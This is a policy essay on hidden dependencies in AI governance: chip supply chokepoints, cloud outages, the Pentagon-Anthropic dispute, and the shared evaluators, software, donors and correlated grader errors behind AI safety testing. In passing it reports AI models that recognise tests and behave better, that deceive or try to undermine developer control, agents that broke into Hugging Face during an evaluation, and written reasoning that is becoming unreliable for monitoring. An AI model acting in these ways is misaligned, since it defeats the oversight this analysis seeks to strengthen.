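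The dispute has ended in practice, but the legal case is not settled. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, reports that a federal judge in California ruled on 27 August that the government could stop buying Claude but could not punish Anthropic by blacklisting it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate supply chain risk designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

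Michael feared a refusal during an operation, but none happened, and the company's co-operation gave the Pentagon time to get through the dispute. The Pentagon chose to use several models from different companies, which should help in the next dispute as long as each one is cleared, connected and in regular use. Signing a contract for a second model would leave most of that work undone.

### What financial regulators can see

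Banking regulators have a harder task than the Pentagon, which could consult its own contracts, because they must find out what thousands of other organisations use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025) that most authorities were at an early stage of this work. They lacked common definitions of AI, could not easily compare data between countries, and struggled to judge which AI services were critical to a bank. Collecting better data was also expensive.

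The FSB paid particular attention to generative AI, where banks rely on a few companies for chips, cloud computing and ready-made models. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms to name their outside suppliers of AI. The top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Of the firms surveyed, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used.

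A survey's findings depend on how many layers of suppliers it covers. Suppose three banks each buy a fraud-detection system from a different software company. Two of the companies use the same AI model, the third uses a different one, and both models run on one cloud. The table applies the concentration index used for neon.

| What the regulator asks each bank | Answers | Concentration index |
| --- | --- | --- |
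| Who sold you the system? | Three different companies | 0.33 |
| Whose model does it use? | Two the same, one different | 0.56 |
| Which cloud does the model run on? | All the same | 1.00 |

A bank may be able to answer only the first question. The EU's DORA registers are the best existing tool for going further. Supervisors used them to draw up a list of critical providers, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving them out may have been a fair reading of the registers, since banks often buy these companies' models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But supervisors would then see the cloud company and could miss the model behind it.

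### Rival services that failed together

On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users at the same time because both relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic and filters out attacks. A government office might reasonably treat the two as backups for each other, since they come from competing companies with different models and staff. The list that the EU supervisors published that day did not include Cloudflare.

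Cloudflare attributed the outage to a routine change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The program that handles customers' traffic had a fixed limit on the file's size, and it crashed when the oversized file reached machines across the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

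A month earlier, on 20 October, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had shown that redundancy can cause a failure. AWS ran three copies of the program that updated the internet addresses of one of its main databases, so that updates would continue if one copy stopped. One copy fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, just as another copy was deleting old sets. This left the database with no address, and other services in AWS's Northern Virginia region could not find it. Full recovery took about fifteen hours.

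Perplexity, an AI search service, was among the services that went down when Amazon's cloud failed. Its users can choose between models from several rival companies, but this didn't help because Perplexity itself depended on that cloud. The outage also affected several British banks and the British tax authority's website. Afterwards, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the government why it had not yet placed Amazon under a new regime for supervising critical suppliers to banks.

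Both outages did far less damage than a missing microcontroller. Most offices can survive a few hours without a chatbot, so their time to survive exceeded the time to recover. An office that relies on AI to screen emergency calls or monitor an attack on its network would have much less time. The Pentagon's new collection of models protects it against the loss of one vendor, but not against a fault in any cloud or network the models share. Buyers need to ask who supplies their vendors before they count two services as independent.

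### Chokepoints that regulators use

Governments sometimes want supply to be concentrated. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. The restrictions would achieve little if China could make equally good chips, so they also cover chipmaking machines, above all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, dominate the supply of equipment for other essential steps.

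The policy is workable because the supply chain is concentrated, so three governments can agree on licences for a handful of companies. If there were thirty machine makers in fifteen countries, one uncooperative government could undo the controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this concentration among the main reasons governments can regulate AI through computing power.

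A chokepoint that regulators can use to control AI is also a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it. In January 2022, a fire damaged part of an ASML factory in Berlin that made components for the company's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML recovered without a significant loss of output, but if it hadn't, chipmakers would have had no other supplier. ASML itself relies on the German companies Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers.

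A stoppage at ASML would hurt chipmakers more slowly than a stoppage of neon, because existing machines would keep working. Suppose chipmakers have 300 machines and expect 50 more in the next year. If deliveries stop all year, they will end it with 300 machines instead of 350, about 14% fewer than planned. If spare parts and servicing stop too, the existing machines will gradually fail, and the loss could become much larger. If only deliveries stopped, AI computing power would grow more slowly. Some people would welcome that, but nobody would have chosen it or decided who went without.

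The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. The chokepoint is useful to the United States as a policy tool only until China can replace the machines it is denied, and American planners can estimate when that will happen but do not control it.

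Measures to make chip supply more resilient can weaken the controls, since each new source of equipment must also be licensed. The conflict is mild if the new source is in a country that already takes part in the agreement. For example, a spare mirror factory in Japan would protect chipmakers from a fire in Germany without adding another government to the negotiations. A second supplier in a country outside the agreement would give chipmakers the same protection but undermine the controls.

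Enforcement can also depend on one person. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the US export-control agency had a single officer abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region smugglers send restricted chips through. If that officer falls ill, the rules remain in force, but nobody is in place to check where the chips went.

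### What can and cannot be copied

The dependencies behind AI governance are in one respect less serious than those behind a chip, because software and data can be copied and a quartz mine cannot. Anyone can download the CVE catalogue. Cloudflare could send a corrected file to its whole network in minutes, whereas Renesas took nearly three months to restart its Naka factory.

The parts that cannot be copied decide how long recovery takes.

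| Dependency | Quick to copy or replace | Slow to replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE catalogue | Existing entries, numbering format | Agreement on who issues numbers, experienced staff, a funded contract |
| Claude on classified networks | The model, by installing another | Security clearance, workflows, users' habits, agreed terms |
| Cloud and network services | Configuration files | Connections and data that customers have built around one provider |
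| Lithography machines | Design files, if someone steals them | Precision suppliers, trained engineers, the machines themselves |

Access can be slow even when a model is already available. The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, offers military versions of leading models. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official could not build agents on the platform, connect other programs to the model or use it inside an email inbox.

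Unlike neon, software is not used up, so a government that keeps its own copy of an openly available model can run it for as long as it has computers. But the copy goes out of date. A copy of the CVE catalogue taken on the day new entries stopped would be missing nearly 8,000 flaws after a month at the 2026 rate, and attackers would be looking for exactly those. A stored model's time to survive is how long it remains good enough for the job, which might be years for summarising letters and only months for defending a network.

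Software suppliers can also keep some control after delivery. Unlike Sibelco, which has no say in what buyers make from its quartz once it has shipped, an AI company can change a model through updates, refuse to renew a licence, or limit the model's use by contract. Those limits may protect the public, as Anthropic said its own would, so a government should not treat every condition as a supply problem. But it needs to settle the conditions before it builds its work around one company's model, while it can still turn down the contract.

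Administrative failures are cheaper to guard against than earthquakes, because renewing a contract early costs almost nothing compared with the fortune needed to open a second mine. If CISA had been required to renew or replace the CVE catalogue's contract six months before it expired, it would have handled the matter as routine business in October 2024 and avoided the emergency of April 2025.

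## Hidden dependencies behind AI safety testing

Before releasing a powerful AI model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives users or evades controls. Outside evaluators repeat some of these tests or review how the developer ran them. Multiple checks protect the public less than they seem to if they rely on the same people, software, grading models or donors, just as Honda gained little from having three suppliers that all bought chips from Naka.

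People notice when an evaluator closes or a testing program breaks, and the developer can postpone the release. A mistake in something all the checks rely on is harder to catch, because every check then passes the same faulty model and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### How many organisations can do the work?

Demand for evaluators is rising quickly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

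Company announcements give a rough idea of the supply of outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named five: the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

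Excluding Hugging Face, that makes nine organisations, though others exist. The nine do not all do the same job. For example, SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model and reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

METR, an American nonprofit, appears on all three lists. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which four of the six companies that need auditors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic, and OpenAI plans to have METR examine its largest training run of one kind and its system for monitoring AI agents.

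The teams are small and their projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. If each of the six companies needed six people all year, they would need 36 specialists in total. A large accounting firm could easily find 36 accountants, but few people know how an AI evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual.

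If METR closed, Anthropic would still have Accenture and SecureBio, and OpenAI would have its other three assessors, so METR is neither a sole source nor, strictly, a single point of failure. Replacing it would take time, though, because a new evaluator has to agree terms, pass security checks and learn the company's systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive promised on 12 September to give evaluators employee-level access, and that the company signed its four agreements on 16 November. Nine weeks therefore passed between the promise and the agreements, before any assessment began. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access still falls far short of the promise.

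An evaluator with access to several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. At Anthropic, METR's staff use the company's premises and equipment, which should limit what a break-in at METR could expose.

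### Friends, fees and donors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

These ties have not stopped METR from finding faults at Anthropic. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of an Anthropic risk report. Social ties could still influence which problems evaluators think to look for, and published findings would not reveal that.

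Outsiders often cannot check an evaluator's reasoning. METR was free to state its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removals, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

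Accenture's ties to Anthropic are commercial. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluations. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer. A company that hires both METR and Accenture has at least chosen evaluators with different reasons to be lenient, which is safer than choosing two with the same reason.

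Nonprofit evaluators depend on donors, and many of those in AI safety lost the same donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had become one of the field's largest funders within nine months, and could not pay all the grants it had promised. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, said it would return $1.25 million. Grantees turned to the largest remaining funder, Open Philanthropy, which had to raise its standards for grants because it could not replace all the money. It gave the Alignment Research Center roughly $1.5 million that year, and the evaluation team survived.

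Time to survive can be calculated for charities too. Suppose an evaluator spends $1 million a month, has $6 million in reserve and gets 60% of its income from one donor. If the donor disappears, the reserve covers a gap of $600,000 a month and lasts ten months. If the donor provided 90% of its income, the reserve would last less than seven months. Finding a new donor might normally take eight months, but it will take longer if twenty other organisations have lost the same donor and are asking the same few people for help.

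Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is probably still the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, though nobody keeps an official count. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic. In both cases, one fortune supported an AI developer and some of the people who study the risks of its products.

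Both funders also had close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks over their own ties to the movement. A political campaign against it could therefore damage several evaluators at once, even if their work was sound.

Company money may soon matter more than donations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year between them. The field would then depend less on a few donors and more on the companies it examines.

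### Shared software and data

Many evaluators run their tests with Inspect, a free program that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. Inspect gives a model a series of tasks, records what the model does and scores the results. METR and Apollo have adopted it, so tests by a government institute and two private organisations may all run on the same code.

Another common tool is Petri, which Anthropic developed to look for bad behaviour such as deception. One AI model plays out a scenario with the model under test, and another grades the transcript. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*, a post on a small website, reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and gave it to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Meridian also helps develop Inspect. Few officials would think to list such an organisation as a critical supplier.

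If Meridian closed tomorrow, evaluators could keep using their copies, whereas the CVE catalogue loses value as soon as new entries stop. An unnoticed error would do more harm than a closure. If the scoring code counted a crashed task as safe behaviour, every evaluator using it would understate the danger by a similar amount. The code is public, and more users means more people who might find the mistake, but each may assume that somebody else has checked. Repeating a small sample of tests with different software would take little work and could reveal such an error.

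Hugging Face supplies evaluators with test questions, openly available models and past results. Those who keep copies could work through an outage, but tampering with a popular set of questions could distort many tests without anyone noticing. The site's security is a practical concern, because OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. If the talks with Anthropic succeed, Hugging Face will also become an evaluator, adding checks without adding a supplier.

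### Models that make the same mistakes

A single evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators often have a language model grade them. Two studies tested the assumption that using a grader from a different company provides independence.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. It measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

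| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself.

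For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The grader has no answer key, so it relies on its own answers, 20 of which are wrong, including 15 on questions the model also got wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15, the grader marks nine wrong answers as correct. It also marks the model's right answers as wrong on the five questions that only the grader missed, so the model scores 74. If their wrong answers matched on only a third of the 15, the five mistakes in each direction would cancel out and the model would get the correct score of 70.

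Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. They measured the similarity between a grader and a model by how much their answers, including their mistakes, overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. Graders gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Better models also resembled the graders more, which explained part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One grader, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

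Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models improved. This appears to support Kim and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both used results from Hugging Face's ranking and a flaw in it could affect both. Goel and colleagues acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy, but this matters less and gives no particular reason to doubt the result.

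Errors in the answer key could explain part of the trend. Kim and colleagues' Helm questions come from MMLU, a widely used test, and a 2024 re-check, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When the key is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly and appear to make the same mistake. As a model improves, such cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

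More recent work suggests that the problem is real but leaves its size uncertain. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. In about half of these shared errors, the models called two sentences contradictory when most people did not, which looks like a real shared bias.

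Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are stronger models from three competing companies. Each model chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Wrong answer keys could again be part of the explanation. If each model disagrees with the key on 8% of items and the key is wrong in half of those cases, the correlation would be about 0.48 even if the models' real mistakes were independent.

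Adding more models does not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. A different kind of automated grader may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models and ordinary language models still shared errors.

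Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models the same question in several ways and looking for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method misses errors that models make consistently, because those errors produce no contradictions.

### Two checks with one blind spot

The effect on safety testing is easy to calculate. Suppose each of two checks misses a fault with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. Once the first check has missed a fault, the chance that the second also misses it rises from p to p + r(1 − p). Multiplying this by p gives the chance that both miss it:

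both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two checks each miss 10% of faults and the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, both checks will miss the same fault with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. An official who assumed the checks were independent would expect 1%.

| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Of 100 faults the first check missed, the second finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
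| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The formula fits the measurements for the three recent models. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, it predicts that two of them will be wrong together about 7.4 times as often as independent models would be. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7.

Nobody seems to have measured r for teams of human evaluators, or for spotting a model that hides its intentions. An r of 0.5 therefore only illustrates what could happen and is not an estimate for METR and Apollo.

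The formula also assumes that both checks look for the same fault. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different focus. Apollo, for example, will look for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control, while Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Dividing the work this way covers more problems, but if only one assessor examines a particular danger and misses 10% of faults, the other three do not reduce that figure.

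### A dependency register for one claim

Developers often say that outsiders tested a model before its release. A dependency register makes that claim easier to judge by listing what it relies on. Here is a short one for a typical leading model in late 2026:

| The claim relies on | Typical supplier | What that supplier relies on | Possible protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled testers | METR, Apollo, Transluce | A few specialists and the developer's permission | Agree access with a second evaluator in advance |
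| The version tested | The developer | Its release schedule and its choice of what to share | Record which versions the evaluator saw, and when |
| Published evidence | The evaluator | The developer's consent | A right to disclose what the developer removed |
| Test software | Inspect, Petri | The UK AI Security Institute, Meridian Labs | Repeat a sample with different software |
| Questions and comparison models | Hugging Face | Its security and the accuracy of the answer keys | Keep verified copies and some unpublished questions |
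| Grading | A language model | Its maker, sometimes the company under test | Have people grade a random sample |
| Money | The developer or a few donors | Fortunes often tied to AI companies | Pooled funding and a year's reserves |

The register is most useful when two evaluators each fill one in, because any supplier that appears in both is a dependency their tests share. European financial supervisors find common suppliers in banks' registers the same way. Two evaluators with different staff could still have the same supplier in four or five rows.

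In the second row, "before release" can mean several things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it benefits from this argument, but the dates support it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 that included versions from before the release.

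The register should also record what the evaluators tested. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside tests of GPT-5 that covered deception, cyberattacks, long autonomous tasks and laboratory planning. A reader who sees only "independently tested" cannot tell whether the tests covered the danger that worries them.

Apollo has negotiated terms with OpenAI that help with the third row. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

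Much monitoring of AI models also relies on reading the reasoning they write out before acting, and this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do.

### When concentration is worth having

Skilled evaluators are scarce, so spreading them over more organisations can make testing worse. Suppose the specialists could form one strong team that misses 5% of faults, or two weaker teams that each miss 20%. If the correlation between the weaker teams' misses were 0.5, 12% of faults would get past both, more than twice as many as the strong team would miss. Two teams would do better only if the correlation were below about 0.06, which is lower than almost any correlation researchers have found between capable models.

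A shared evaluator also makes results easier to compare. METR put four companies through the same exercise in early 2026. If each had hired a different auditor with its own tests, deception rates of 2% at one company and 4% at another might differ only because the second auditor's test was harder. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

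Common standards would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic acknowledges that none yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Meanwhile, the companies are writing their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but the rule would be more credible if someone other than OpenAI had set it.

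Developers can learn to pass a standard test. If everyone relies on one set of questions and it leaks, every company's results become less informative at the same time. Some concentration among evaluators is still sensible, as long as part of the budget goes to a deliberately different check that uses other people, other software and human graders.

A second check does not need to be very good if it misses faults for different reasons than the first. Suppose the main evaluator misses 5% of faults. Adding an equally skilled team whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the main evaluator's would reduce the share of faults missed by both to 2.6%. Adding a mediocre team that misses 30% of faults, independently of the main evaluator, would reduce it to 1.5%.
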